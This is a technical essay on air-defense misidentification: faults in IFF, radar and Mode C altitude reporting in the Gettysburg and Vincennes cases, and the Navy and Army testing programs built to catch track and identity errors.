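A test that drew its faults at random would rarely produce the combination of faults on the Gettysburg. Suppose that IFF is faulty 10% of the time, the ship's radar is restricted 3% of the time, the radar plane's radar is faulty 5% of the time, and four 20-minute watch changes a day take up 5.6% of the time. If these conditions are independent, all four hold at once in one moment out of 120,000.

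The 10% figure is an assumption, but it may be close. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats an unsourced claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If each breakdown lasted 13 minutes, the systems would have been down about 10% of the time.

In operation, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. Jets and helicopters can return at about the same time at the end of a mission, and a night of fighting strains equipment and crews at once. The real chance of the combination is therefore probably higher than one in 120,000, but nobody can calculate it without records of when each fault occurred. Testers should inject the faults together.

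The Gettysburg's faults were also partial. When IFF fails completely, every friendly aircraft loses its replies and the crew can see that something is wrong. When it fails for one jet in ten, the other nine keep their friendly symbols and make the tenth look more suspicious. A simulator that can only switch equipment on or off would leave out this effect. The faults need separate injections:

| Fault | What the tester changes | What stays normal |
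|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF display | An aircraft's old replies remain on the screen after it has moved on. | The aircraft's radar track |
| Missing Mode V replies | The ship receives no encrypted replies from some friendly aircraft for several minutes. | Replies from other friendly aircraft |
| Reply that fails to correlate | The ship receives a valid reply, but the software does not attach it to the track. | The reply itself and the track's position |
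| Missing PPLI messages | One jet's own reports stop. | Link 16 for everyone else |
| Restricted radar | The ship's radar detects nothing in one sector, then resumes. | Detections in other sectors |
| Faulty radar plane | The plane's tracks become intermittent. | Its voice radio |

IFF, Link 16, the ship's radar and the radar plane can each be working or degraded, which gives 16 combinations. Testers can run all of them on the combat system alone, with the same returning jets each time, and note which ones leave a friendly jet without its identity. Only those combinations need testing with a crew. Each should be run with and without a warning about the faults, and with and without a change of watch, which makes four runs per combination. If five combinations remove the identity, crews do 20 runs rather than 64.

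Testing the change of watch requires two teams. The first team should work with the faulty equipment long enough to notice its behavior, then hand over to the second in the usual way, without a script from the testers. A run that starts with a fresh team just briefed on the state of its equipment omits the handover, when the Gettysburg's crew may have lost that information. Testers should record what the first team knew and what it passed on, so that they can tell a poor handover from a fault that nobody noticed.

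The plan should also change during the run. On the Gettysburg, the reassigned jets returned on a schedule that the watch team did not understand, after hours in which other contacts really had been missiles and drones. A test could give the crew a list of expected aircraft, change it after the strikes, and announce the change in a radio message that some operators miss. The crew should face several real attacks before the aircraft return.

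A test that counts only aircraft shot down would miss most of the errors. The Gettysburg shot down one jet, launched at a second and targeted a third. In February 2024, according to Ubirata Online, a German warship in the same campaign mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone, but its missiles missed because its radar malfunctioned. Testers should count each of these as a wrong decision, even when the missile misses or the crew holds fire at the last moment.

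## Wrong altitudes and misread altitude trends

Altitude mattered in several of these shootdowns. As the Tornado began to descend, it met Patriot's criteria for a missile, and the Vincennes crew fired on a climbing airliner that they believed was diving. In the US Department of Defense report on the Vincennes, Rear Admiral Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft over the Persian Gulf had no hostile intent. He thought a crew would probably not consider an aircraft above 25,000 feet a threat.

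An air-defense system can get altitude from its own radar, which calculates height from the direction of the echo, or from the aircraft's transponder, which reports pressure altitude in Mode C. The two altitudes can differ by hundreds of feet even when both sources work correctly. If the software switches from one to the other, the difference can look like a climb or a descent.

### Radar height

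A radar measures how far away an echo is and how far above the horizontal it arrives. Software turns these into a height above the antenna:

h ≈ R sin E + R² / (2ka),

where R is the range, E the elevation angle and a the Earth's radius. The second term corrects for the Earth's curvature, and k, normally 4/3, allows for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves downward. When the airliner was 34 nautical miles from the Vincennes, the ship's system had it at 6,160 feet. Curvature accounts for about 770 feet of that, and an elevation angle of 1.5 degrees for the rest.

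Angle errors cause larger height errors at longer range. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts the height by 85 feet at 8 miles, 360 feet at 34 miles and 1,060 feet at 100 miles. But a constant error of this size hardly affects the altitude trend. A level aircraft approaching at 380 knots would seem to descend at only about 70 feet per minute.

Near the horizon, the radar also receives echoes that have bounced off the sea, which makes the angle hard to measure. A duct like the one over the Strait of Hormuz that morning can cause a larger error. The formula gives an altitude of about 1,460 feet for an echo that arrives horizontally from 47 miles, the range at which the Vincennes first detected the airliner. Inside a duct, radio waves follow the surface, so an aircraft a few hundred feet up can return an echo at nearly the same angle. Software that assumes normal bending would place it about 1,000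 feet too high. While the Vincennes's radar was tracking the airliner in its low-elevation mode, the consoles displayed the Mode C altitude instead of the radar's.

### Mode C altitude

A transponder reports an altitude that the aircraft's equipment calculates from air pressure. The calculation assumes a standard atmosphere, in which sea-level pressure is 1,013.25 millibars, sea-level temperature is 15°C, and the temperature falls by about 2°C per 1,000 feet. Pilots flying low adjust their altimeters to the local pressure, but transponders always use the standard value. This helps keep aircraft safely apart, because two aircraft in the same air have nearly the same error. However, the error makes it harder for an air-defense system to compare a transponder's report with a radar height.

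Mode C also reports altitude in steps of 100 feet. The reported altitude of a level aircraft near the boundary between two steps may alternate between them. If the display updates every four seconds and calculates the trend from the last two readings, a single step looks like a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute.

Garbled replies can produce much larger errors. The transponder encodes altitude as a pattern of pulses in which neighboring altitudes differ by one pulse, but some pulses represent large steps. When two aircraft close together reply at the same moment, a receiver may read one aircraft's pulse as part of the other's reply. The table shows how one extra pulse changes a report of 31,500 feet.

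| Extra pulse | Altitude received | Error |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 31,400 ft | −100 ft |
| B2 | 32,000 ft | +500 ft |
| B1 | 34,000 ft | +2,500 ft |
| A4 | 38,000 ft | +6,500 ft |
| A2 | 46,000 ft | +14,500 ft |

These errors differ from the bell-shaped noise that simulations usually add to positions. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of 14,500 feet, but a 500-foot jump is harder to tell from a real maneuver.

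### A false altitude over China

The same code can be corrupted before it leaves the aircraft. Many older aircraft send altitude to the transponder over a Gillham interface, a set of parallel wires with one for each pulse. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Errors in Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems* reports British Airways' preliminary findings on a near miss that probably began with a fault in this wiring.

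On June 28, 1999, two Boeing 747s were flying toward each other over China, one at 31,500 feet and the other at 33,500. *British Airways/Korean Air near miss, Chinese airspace, 28 June 1999*, by the German research group RVS, identifies them as Korean Air Flight 507 and British Airways Flight 27. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that interrogates nearby transponders and issues instructions to climb or descend. The lower aircraft's transponder was probably reporting 33,900 feet, 2,400 feet too high.

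The lower aircraft's TCAS used the same wrong altitude for its own position, so it calculated that the other 747 was 400 feet below and commanded a climb. The crew followed the command and climbed toward the other aircraft. The British Airways TCAS initially rejected the faulty reports and showed the other aircraft 1,900 feet below, based on an extrapolated altitude. About ten seconds before the aircraft passed, it commanded a descent, probably because the two systems had coordinated opposite maneuvers. The 747s passed at the same altitude, and only a sideways gap of about 200 meters prevented a collision. TCAS had not created that gap, because it gives only vertical commands.

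Extra pulses in the altitude code could explain the size of the error. One extra B1 pulse changes 31,500 feet to 34,000, and an extra C4 pulse as well gives exactly 33,900. British Airways' investigators did not say which wires were at fault, but thought a simple interface fault could have caused the shift. No cockpit instrument used that data, so the crew could not see the error. The equipment should have compared two altitude sources and shut itself down if they differed by more than 500 feet, but a faulty connector had disabled the comparison. Neither the crew nor maintenance staff could tell without a specific check.

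RVS traces the problem to a physical anomaly in the TCAS equipment. British Airways found that TCAS had worked as expected on bad data, but its investigators wanted changes to how TCAS handles a sudden jump in altitude. The British Airways account is preliminary, but it explains the mechanism in more detail than the RVS account.

ATSB also describes an error that comparing two sources would not have caught. A Douglas DC-8 flying from Auckland toward Honolulu set off a TCAS alert aboard a 747 flying 2,000 feet above it. Controllers near Honolulu later found that the DC-8's transponder was reporting an altitude that differed from the crew's by 1,500 feet. The operator first blamed a faulty encoder, but US investigators found that the aircraft's central air data computer had been sending bad data to both transponders, so switching to the other one would not have helped. The cockpit instruments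 looked normal.

Ground controllers may also miss errors like these because their radars interrogate an aircraft every 6 to 10 seconds, compared with every second for TCAS, and modern radar networks smooth out sudden jumps. An air-defense crew that relies on a smoothed civilian picture has the same problem.

Confusing meters with feet is another possible source of error. ATSB (2000) investigated a July 1999 incident involving a 747 and a Tupolev Tu-154, and noted that some Eastern Bloc transponders could report altitude in either unit. The investigators could not determine whether the Tupolev had such a transponder. If a receiver treated meters as feet, an aircraft at 13,500 feet would appear to be at about 4,100 feet. If it were climbing at 1,570 feet per minute, it would still appear to be climbing, but at only about 480 feet per minute.

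### Two altitudes for one airliner

The Vincennes tapes include both Mode C and radar altitudes for one airliner. The ship received the airliner's last Mode C altitude, 12,900 feet, at 06:54:41. When the first missile hit two seconds later, the radar showed it at 13,500 feet.

Part of the 600-foot gap is due to the climb between the two readings. The radar altitude rose from 12,950 feet to 13,500 in the 21 seconds before the hit, which is about 1,570 feet per minute, or roughly 50 feet in the two seconds between readings. That leaves a gap of about 550 feet. Elsewhere the US Department of Defense report gives the time of the last Mode C reading as three seconds before the hit, which would reduce the gap by another 26 feet.

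The weather explains some of the rest. At 04:00, almost three hours earlier, the ship recorded a surface pressure of 998 millibars and an air temperature of 28.3°C. Low pressure makes Mode C read too high, and at 998 millibars an accurate transponder at sea level would have reported about 420 feet. Pressure alone would therefore have put Mode C above the radar altitude, but the tapes show it below.

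Heat has the opposite effect. Warm air expands, so an aircraft has to climb farther to reach a given pressure, and Mode C reads too low. The two effects combine as

true altitude ≈ (M − 420) × (1 + ΔT / T),

where M is the Mode C altitude in feet, ΔT is how much warmer the air is than the standard atmosphere, and T is the average standard temperature of the air below the aircraft, in kelvins. The surface was 13.3 degrees warmer than standard. If that held all the way up, a Mode C altitude of 12,900 feet corresponds to

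12,480 × (1 + 13.3 / 275) ≈ 13,080 feet.

Heat adds about 600 feet and pressure subtracts 420, so surface weather accounts for about 180 of the 550 feet, or about a third.

The air higher up may have been further above its standard-atmosphere temperature than the air at the surface. A surface duct often forms where warm, dry air lies over cooler, moist air, and the deserts around the Gulf could supply the warm air in July. If the air below the airliner averaged 21 degrees above standard, that would account for the whole gap.

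| Mode C altitude | True altitude if the air was 13°C above standard | True altitude if it was 21°C above standard |
|---|---|---|
| 420 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 6,000 ft | 5,840 ft | 6,000 ft |
| 9,200 ft | 9,200 ft | 9,450 ft |
| 12,900 ft | 13,080 ft | 13,450 ft |

Temperatures from a weather balloon that morning would show whether hot air accounts for the remaining 370 feet. Otherwise, the difference would have to come from rounding, the airliner's altimetry and the radar. If the radar alone were responsible, its elevation angle would have been off by more than 0.4 degrees, which would produce an error of more than 2,000 feet at 47 miles. Hot air seems the more likely explanation.

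The table also shows why subtracting a fixed correction from Mode C doesn't work. With the surface temperatures, Mode C reads too high below about 9,200 feet and too low above it. A system that measured the difference while an airliner was low and applied it throughout the climb would correct in the wrong direction above that altitude.

### When the display changes source

Suppose a console had displayed the radar's 13,500 feet and, at its next update, the transponder's 12,900. The Vincennes sent its track reports over Link 11 every four seconds. A 600-foot drop in that time is a descent of 9,000 feet per minute.

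Admiral Crowe pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away and above 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. At the airliner's speed of 383 knots, it would have covered the nine miles in 85 seconds, so it would have had to descend at about 9,200 feet per minute to reach the ship from 13,000 feet.

The two recorded altitudes are not exactly simultaneous, and the airliner would have kept climbing between updates. To allow for both, the rate on the display can be written as

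v′ = v − Δ / t,

where v is the true climb rate, Δ the difference between the sources, and t the time between the readings that the software compares. With a climb of 1,570 feet per minute, a difference of 550 feet and four seconds between readings, the apparent descent is about 6,700 feet per minute. If the readings are 21 seconds apart, the airliner appears to fly level. If they are a minute apart, it appears to climb at about 1,000 feet per minute. The false descent lasts only until both readings come from the same source, but an operator who calls out "descending" in those few seconds may not correct it.

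The consoles on the Vincennes did change altitude source that day, but from Mode C to radar. At about 06:50, as the airliner left the radar's low-elevation mode, its radar altitude replaced the transponder's on the consoles and on Link 11. At 6,000 feet, by the estimates above, the two differed by between zero and 160 feet, at most about six seconds of climb. The crew's next recorded challenges gave higher altitudes, so the change seems to have misled nobody. The timeline contains no change back to Mode C, and the ship was sending the radar altitude over Link 11 at the moment of the hit. A change of source therefore does not explain why the crew believed the airliner was descending.

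The same altitude step can appear on a link even if no console changes source. If a ship that uses radar height hands reporting responsibility to one that uses Mode C, every unit that depends on the link sees the track drop by the difference between the two altitudes. Operators are unlikely to suspect the handover, because the track number stays the same and both ships' data may be good.

### The altitude display in 1988

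To read the airliner's altitude, someone on the Vincennes had to select its track and look at a text readout that listed eleven items, including track number, course, speed, altitude, bearing and range. The captain and his advisers also faced four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed tracks as symbols on a map. An operator could label a symbol with up to 24 characters, but the screens could not show altitude in real time.

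Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design so that crews could display altitude there. Crowe also wanted the Navy to examine an indication such as "ascending" or "descending." After watching a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, Crowe wrote that the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci said the investigation would lead to modified displays on the cruisers and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

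Crowe's proposal addresses the mistake more directly. A number on the large screen would have shown Rogers that the airliner was at 12,000 feet, but he would have had to remember an earlier number to know that it was climbing. He was fighting gunboats at the time, and he preferred to rely on operators who, he said, were better trained than he was to read the consoles. A single word giving the trend would be easier for the captain to use, but it depends on software that calculates the trend correctly.

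That calculation is sensitive to noise. If each altitude reading has a random error of 100 feet, comparing readings four seconds apart gives a rate that is typically off by about 2,100 feet per minute. That error is larger than the airliner's actual climb rate, and the display would show "descending" almost a quarter of the time. With readings 20 seconds apart, the typical error falls to about 420 feet per minute, and the display would wrongly show "descending" about once in 10,000 comparisons.

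The longer interval delays a genuine warning only slightly. If the airliner had suddenly switched from climbing to diving at 6,000 feet per minute, the 20-second comparison would have turned negative after about four seconds. The software should also restart the calculation whenever the altitude source changes. Otherwise, the 550-foot step cancels almost exactly 20 seconds of climb.

Crowe also suggested that the captain's air-warfare adviser, or the officer in charge of the air-warfare consoles, should confirm important reports such as a descent, especially when they come just as the captain is about to fire. On the Vincennes, this would have taken only a few seconds.

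### The TADMUS experiments

The Office of Naval Research also sponsored a program to study how crews make such decisions, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace its origin to the Vincennes and to USS Stark, a frigate that Iraq attacked by mistake in 1987. The Stark's crew had failed to defend themselves against a real attack, so teaching crews only to hesitate would not have helped.

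TADMUS researchers worked on training and a new display. They ran experiments in a laboratory with six workstations that simulated the consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. Some training experiments used individuals, but most used teams of three or five. The display experiments mainly used pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) began by testing officers with existing equipment. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, they reported that these systems did not serve even experienced decision makers well in busy simulated peacekeeping missions close to shore. Since inexperience could not explain the results, they support Crowe's view that the displays needed work.

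The researchers designed the prototype display around two ways experienced people make decisions. In recognition-primed decision making, an officer recognizes a situation as a familiar type and acts on the first response that seems workable. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence. Aboard the Vincennes, the story was that an F-14 was attacking.

The prototype had six modules, with windows that included alerts, a profile of the selected track, a comparison of the track with normal behavior, and a list of possible responses. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, based the design on an analysis of the decisions that officers face in a combat information center. The comparison window could help an officer who has settled on the wrong explanation of a track, because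 it also shows the evidence that doesn't fit.

In the experiments, both the new display and the training improved performance under stress. The researchers then combined them in a final experiment with complete air-defense teams, including the commanding officer, tactical action officer and air-warfare coordinator. McCarthy and colleagues describe a later result of the program, an interactive course that sailors could take aboard ship at their own pace. By then, budget cuts, smaller crews and more time overseas had increased the need for training at sea.

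The results are limited because largely the same researchers designed and evaluated the display, and because laboratory stress may be a poor substitute for combat. In one experiment on team training, the training clearly changed how teams performed, but the experiment did not show a conclusive effect from the level of stress. This does not disprove the Navy specialists' theory that stress distorted what the Vincennes crew perceived, since nobody in the laboratory believed that a fighter was about to attack them.

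Testing pairs of senior officers also leaves out how the false altitudes spread by voice on the Vincennes, from a petty officer to the captain's adviser and then to the captain. A better display gives the captain a chance to notice the contradiction, but he still has to choose between the display and a trusted colleague who is shouting. Testing that choice requires the whole team, with at least one person reporting something the display contradicts.

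A new display cannot correct a wrong altitude it receives, but its format affects how much harm the error does. If the software switches altitude sources during a climb, a one-word trend label can change to "descending" with no sign of why. A plot of altitude over time would show a 550-foot dip in a rising line, and an officer could see at a glance that the aircraft had been climbing before and after it.

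## Linked test sites for naval and army air defense

While the TADMUS researchers were testing officers at simulated consoles, the US Navy was finding that the software behind its real consoles could give different ships different pictures of which aircraft were in the air. In 1998 the problem kept two cruisers from deploying. The Navy responded by connecting shore laboratories around the country into a mock battle group and feeding them all the same simulated battle. The US Army ran into similar faults in 2016, when it tried to join radars and launchers that had belonged to separate systems. Its tests relied more on soldiers and live flights than the Navy's did.

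### Two cruisers that missed their deployment

The Gettysburg also carried the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a radar-sharing network that should give every ship the same track for an airliner, even ships whose own radar cannot detect it.

But the ship's combat system may already have one track for that airliner from the ship's own radar and another from Link 11 or Link 16. The software has to recognize that all three tracks represent one aircraft, and it has to pair the CEC track number with the link track number. A software change on either side can break the pairing.

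USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg were the first ships to install CEC, according to Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998). The Navy spent $10 million upgrading their computers. Richard Price, a naval analyst at the General Accounting Office, said the computers still did not work together properly and the ships had only a limited ability to launch weapons. The Navy kept both cruisers from deploying with a battle group. It also moved CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000 and postponed the decision on full production. Price's office recommended that Congress cut $47.3 million from CEC's budget for the following year.

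*Distributed and end-to-end testing*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Le, lists the track faults that the Navy encountered across the fleet. They include dual tracks, conflicts over identity and reporting responsibility, friendly aircraft displayed as unknown, and tracks that disappeared without any operator dropping them. The same aircraft could also have different identities on different ships. The cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg probably had some of these faults, but Route Fifty does not list them, and it is not established which ones they had.

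CEC was only part of the problem. The Navy had introduced and upgraded several combat systems at different times, and they ran different programs for identifying and managing tracks (U.S. Naval Institute, 2001). Crews used workarounds such as shouting warnings from console to console. Tom Pendergraft, an official at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, said that interoperability had generally not been a specific requirement for individual programs. A contractor could therefore deliver a system that met its specification but produced tracks that did not match those on a nearby ship. In August 1998 the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the Navy to certify every deploying battle group's combat systems for interoperability.

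### A battle group made of laboratories

Until then, the Navy had mostly found such faults late, when it put the systems together aboard ship or at its test center on Wallops Island, Virginia. The Distributed Engineering Plant was meant to find them earlier by linking the laboratories that already had copies of each system. Engineers studied the idea in mid-1998 and started building the plant late that year. The U.S. Naval Institute (1999) describes the first trial, a six-week test of the systems of the carrier John F. Kennedy's battle group that linked eight sites from Virginia to California over leased telephone lines. The trial covered several versions of Aegis and the older systems on the carrier and frigates, but not CEC, which the engineers planned to add in June 1999 for the Dwight D. Eisenhower's group. Nine more battle groups had gone through the process by March 2001.

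The Navy later asked CNA, a research organization that analyzes naval operations, to review how it planned these tests. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes the Plant as a hardware-in-the-loop facility that simulates both the radar inputs and the data links. An operations center at Dahlgren, Virginia, sends one scripted air battle to all the sites at once, and each combat system responds as if it were at sea with the others. Operators touch the consoles as little as possible, so the results reflect the software.

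One configuration planned for 2008 shows how much the software had to reconcile:

| System | Networks | Track quality set by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier-based radar plane | CEC, Link 16 | 5 |
| Newer Aegis version | CEC, Link 16 | 5 |
| Ship self-defense system | CEC, Link 16 | 8 |
| Older Aegis version | Link 16, Link 11 | 11 |
| Older combat direction system | Link 11 | 5 |

A report from the radar plane could reach the older combat direction system only after the older Aegis ship had translated it from Link 16 into Link 11. If the software used the quality settings unchanged, the older Aegis ship would outscore every other unit by more than the two-point margin and report every aircraft it tracked. That ship was not on CEC and computed its tracks differently, so the three CEC units would constantly have to match their shared tracks with its reports.

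### How a common script exposes track faults

Suppose the script includes an airliner and a friendly fighter whose paths cross. Each site's simulator turns the two scripted positions into the radar returns that its own ship would receive. The combat systems form tracks, exchange them over the simulated links, and record what they hold. After the run, analysts match every recorded track to the scripted aircraft nearest to it. The invented results below would come from three ships:

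| | Older Aegis ship | Newer Aegis ship | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner before crossing | 04131, neutral | 04131, neutral | 04131, neutral |
| Fighter before crossing | 03305, friend | 03305, friend | 03305, friend |
| Airliner after crossing | 04131, neutral | 03305, friend | 04131, neutral, and 02260, unknown |
| Fighter after crossing | 03305, friend | 04131, neutral | 03305, unknown |

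The newer Aegis ship has swapped the two aircraft. The carrier has a dual track for the airliner, and its identity for the fighter conflicts with the older Aegis ship's. The analysts can then search the recorded messages for the one that came just before each error, change one system or setting, and rerun the script. The Navy called the search for the causes of recurring failures "root-cause" testing and was planning a round of it in 2001.

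Testers need the script because comparing ships shows only whether they disagree. If all three ships had swapped the aircraft, their displays would have matched despite the error. CEC makes such a shared error more likely because its ships share measurements as well as software. At sea, testers would need an independent record of both aircraft to notice the swap.

The Navy's requirements for these tests follow the same logic. Foster and colleagues list requirements that each object have a single track, that its track number not change, and that all units agree on its number, identity and position. Scoring a run also requires further definitions, such as how close a track must be to an aircraft to count as its track.

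### Ten faults from one test

Foster and colleagues list ten high-priority faults from a test for the carrier Nimitz. Five appear below, with effects inferred from how the links work.

| System | Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlock and correlation software | Changed identities incorrectly on Link 16 | A friendly aircraft loses its friendly label. |
| AWACS radar plane | Paired one Link 11 track number with several Link 16 numbers | Ships on Link 11 mistake reports on different aircraft for reports on one. |
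| Newer Aegis version | Sent surveillance reports on an aircraft that was itself active on Link 16 | Other units hold two tracks for a friendly jet. |
| Newer Aegis version | Named the wrong unit as controlling an aircraft | A crew asks the wrong unit about it. |
| Older combat direction system | Left a track marked as engaged after another unit had broken off | A crew thinks someone is still shooting at it. |

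The Navy graded the severity of the ten faults from 1, the worst, to 5. Four were graded 2 and six were graded 4. The AWACS fault resembles "dual designation", in which two aircraft share one number. Rear Admiral Fogarty's team looked for dual designation on Link 11 in 1988, and twenty years later a test on land could produce this kind of fault on demand.

A test of one system alone would have missed most of these faults because they arose between systems. An Aegis ship that sends a surveillance report on a friendly jet may be tracking the jet accurately. The error appears only when another unit has both that report and the jet's own report.

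Finding a fault did not guarantee a repair. Pendergraft said in 2001 that the Navy still had to decide on a process for making the fixes. In the test for the Nimitz, the AWACS fault was instead recorded as a known limitation, and Navy staff were supposed to pass such limitations on to trainers and crews. Telling crews about faults matters as much as the test itself. In Kevin Eyer's unofficial account, nobody told the Gettysburg's crew about the software faults that hid friendly aircraft from them.

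### What the Plant leaves out

The 2001 U.S. Naval Institute article describes it as an advantage that the Plant could simulate systems without the ducting and fading that distort results at sea. This helps testers find the cause of a software fault, because the weather cannot change between runs, but it also removes a condition that probably contributed to the misidentification of Flight 655. The Plant's emulated links had a similar limitation. Greg Monteith, the Plant's technical coordinator, said in 1999 that the test depended on these links behaving like real radio, and his team ran a separate validation to check this. A validation at normal signal strength would not show whether the emulation also reproduced partly lost messages.

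Tests that keep operators away from the consoles cannot reproduce most of what went wrong on the Vincennes, such as a supervisor attributing a reply to the wrong aircraft or a petty officer wrongly reporting a descent. Using the same scenario for everything also limited the tests. Foster and colleagues found this "not adequate" to cover all the test objectives and suggested adding a few specialized tracks to the standard air-defense exercise.

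A short test can also miss intermittent faults. According to one unsourced claim, the Gettysburg's identification systems failed 11 times a day, or about once every 2.2 hours on average. If that is correct and the failures came at random times, there would be a 63% chance of no failure during a one-hour test and about a 25% chance of none during three such tests.

Money and time also limited the tests. The Navy removed the program's funding from its fiscal 2002 plan and restored only enough for air defense. It began "difference" tests, which examined only the parts of a battle group that had changed. By 2009 the Plant was running three or four interoperability tests a year. Five systems with three versions each would have 243 combinations. At nine configurations per test and four tests a year, the Plant would need almost seven years to try them all, by which time the versions would have changed.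 Testing the group about to deploy is a sensible compromise, but it relies on nobody changing the software afterward.

Foster and colleagues redrew the network diagram for one planned test because the original was hard to read in black and white. The committee that certifies the ships then spotted two configuration mistakes in the test setup that nobody had noticed.

The U.S. Navy's budget text for fiscal 2014 still required every strike force to go through the Plant before deploying. By the fiscal 2020 request, the Navy was using a successor, the Distributed Integration and Interoperability Assessment Capability. If the rule was still in force in 2024, the Gettysburg's strike group went through such a test before it sailed.

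Tests at sea continued to reveal problems with CEC. In September 2000 the U.S. Department of Defense (2000) announced that a large trial, which included the Hue City and the Vicksburg, had verified "specific critical technical measures". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged the shipboard system effective in 2002 but still found problems in how it worked with ships' combat systems. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, from its fiscal 2016 report, notes that under certain conditions some messages did not reach every unit, which gave ships inconsistent pictures. In March 2025, three months after the Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18, the cruiser Chosin practiced tracking with a destroyer over CEC. DOT&E reported that the exercises revealed performance issues in both Aegis and CEC, and that mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin cut the test short.

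### A joint version that came late for Patriot

In June 1999 senior officials in the Pentagon and on the Joint Staff proposed extending the Navy's approach to all the services. *JDEP Strategy Final Report* (Dahmann and Tindall, 2001) set out the plan for this Joint Distributed Engineering Plant (JDEP). Each service would keep its own laboratories and lend them to the others, under the slogan "Build, use, share". The first event was to connect four sites for air and missile defense, with larger events to follow.

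In *Joint Distributed Engineering Plant*, Holderness (2003) briefed an industry conference on the project on April 3, the day after a Patriot battery shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18. One diagram placed Patriot, Aegis, radar planes and fighters around a "single integrated air picture". The Defense Science Board later found that such systems could not correlate their tracks in Iraq. The project was less than four years old and had started small, so it could hardly have fixed this problem in time, but a joint test might have revealed it to planners.

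### The Army's first test of its new network

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) was the Army's attempt to close the gap within its own forces. Defense.info's *IBCS at the Crossroads* (2026) traces it to the Army's recognition that separate, single-system networks could not meet the threats of the 2010s. IBCS connects Patriot radars, smaller Sentinel radars and missile launchers through its own network and combines their data into one air picture for crews in operations centers.

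The Army ran a limited user test, a trial with soldiers as operators, from March to May 2016 in New Mexico and Texas. It consisted of three 72-hour periods of continuous operation, two missile flight tests, and hardware-in-the-loop runs. DOT&E had warned that the system was not mature enough.

For most of the continuous operations, workstations showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the real one. DOT&E did not publish the cause. Clutter would produce tracks that wander independently of the target, while a registration error between two radars would produce tracks parallel to the target's. Testers could use recordings to tell the two causes apart, and each would need a different repair.

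IBCS also failed to operate effectively on Link 16. DOT&E reported "significant problems with dual tracks and reporting responsibility", two of the faults that had led the Navy to build its Plant. The 2016 test was the first attempt to use IBCS with the Marine Corps' air operations center. Under the Navy's approach, engineers would have tested that connection in a laboratory first, possibly years earlier.

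Unreliable software made the rest of the system's performance hard to judge. The system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped the mission, against a requirement of 90%. If failures come at a constant rate, that means one about every 26 hours, compared with one about every 680 hours under the requirement. Workstations also lagged and froze, and the median repair took 13 minutes. An airliner at 480 knots flies 104 nautical miles in that time, so a screen frozen that long shows badly outdated tracks. Lag is more dangerous than a freeze because an operator may not notice it.

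DOT&E counted 32 software problems in its two most severe categories as of February 2016, before the test began. The count covers the whole system, so it does not show how many of the problems concerned tracks. In August the Army postponed its decision on starting production.

### From the 2016 failures to operational testing

By late 2017 the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was reporting better results. Soldiers in Texas had fought 26 simulated air battles against hundreds of ballistic missiles and 18 more during a 72-hour run, according to Defense News' *Soldier test of anti-missile command system deemed a success* (2017). CSIS's *Army Tests Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)* repeated a claim that the software faults from 2016 "have been resolved". That may have been true of reliability, but the company's published summary mentions only missiles as threats.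 Battles against ballistic missiles alone would do little to test whether the system could keep track of friendly aircraft, which was Patriot's problem in Iraq.

A 2018 test addressed the Link 16 problem more directly. The company said IBCS had sent its air picture to Navy, Marine Corps and older Army units (ASDNews, 2018). Agreeing on a shared picture is harder, because IBCS must also accept other units' track numbers and give up reporting responsibility when it should.

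The Army repeated the user test from July to September 2020. Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats* (2020) reported that on August 13, IBCS combined data from Patriot and Sentinel radars to track two low-flying cruise missile targets through mountains, and Patriot missiles destroyed both. This was a demanding test of fusion, since terrain can hide a target from one radar while another still sees it. But two hits in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Pandemic travel rules kept DOT&E from observing the 2020 test, and its assessment is classified. The Army made its production decision that November.

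Operational testing took ten months of 2022, and that November Northrop Grumman announced that IBCS was ready for fielding, according to European Security & Defence's *IBCS ready for fielding following the completion of trials* (2022). The Army then had to decide whether to move to full-rate production. The announcement came from the manufacturer, and completing a test does not show that dual tracks had stopped. The title of a May 2026 Defense.info article still described the system as moving from flight tests to "the fight that matters".

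### Control and validation

The Navy could control almost everything in the Plant except the quality of its simulations, while the Army's flights used real radars, terrain and radio but had very little traffic.

| | Navy's Plant | IBCS simulated battles | IBCS live flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Many scripted aircraft | Hundreds of missiles in 2017 | One or two targets at a time in the published cases |
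| Radar errors | Only those that testers simulate | Only those that testers simulate | Real ones, at unknown rates |
| Operators | Almost no involvement | Soldiers | Soldiers |
| Repeating a run | Same script, with one change | Same script, with one change | Never exactly the same |

With one aircraft in the air, any additional track is an error, so even a simple live test exposed false tracks. But a test with one aircraft cannot show swapped track numbers, merged tracks or an identity transferred from one aircraft to another. Testing for those faults live requires at least two cooperating aircraft on crossing paths, and many crossings to measure rare swaps.

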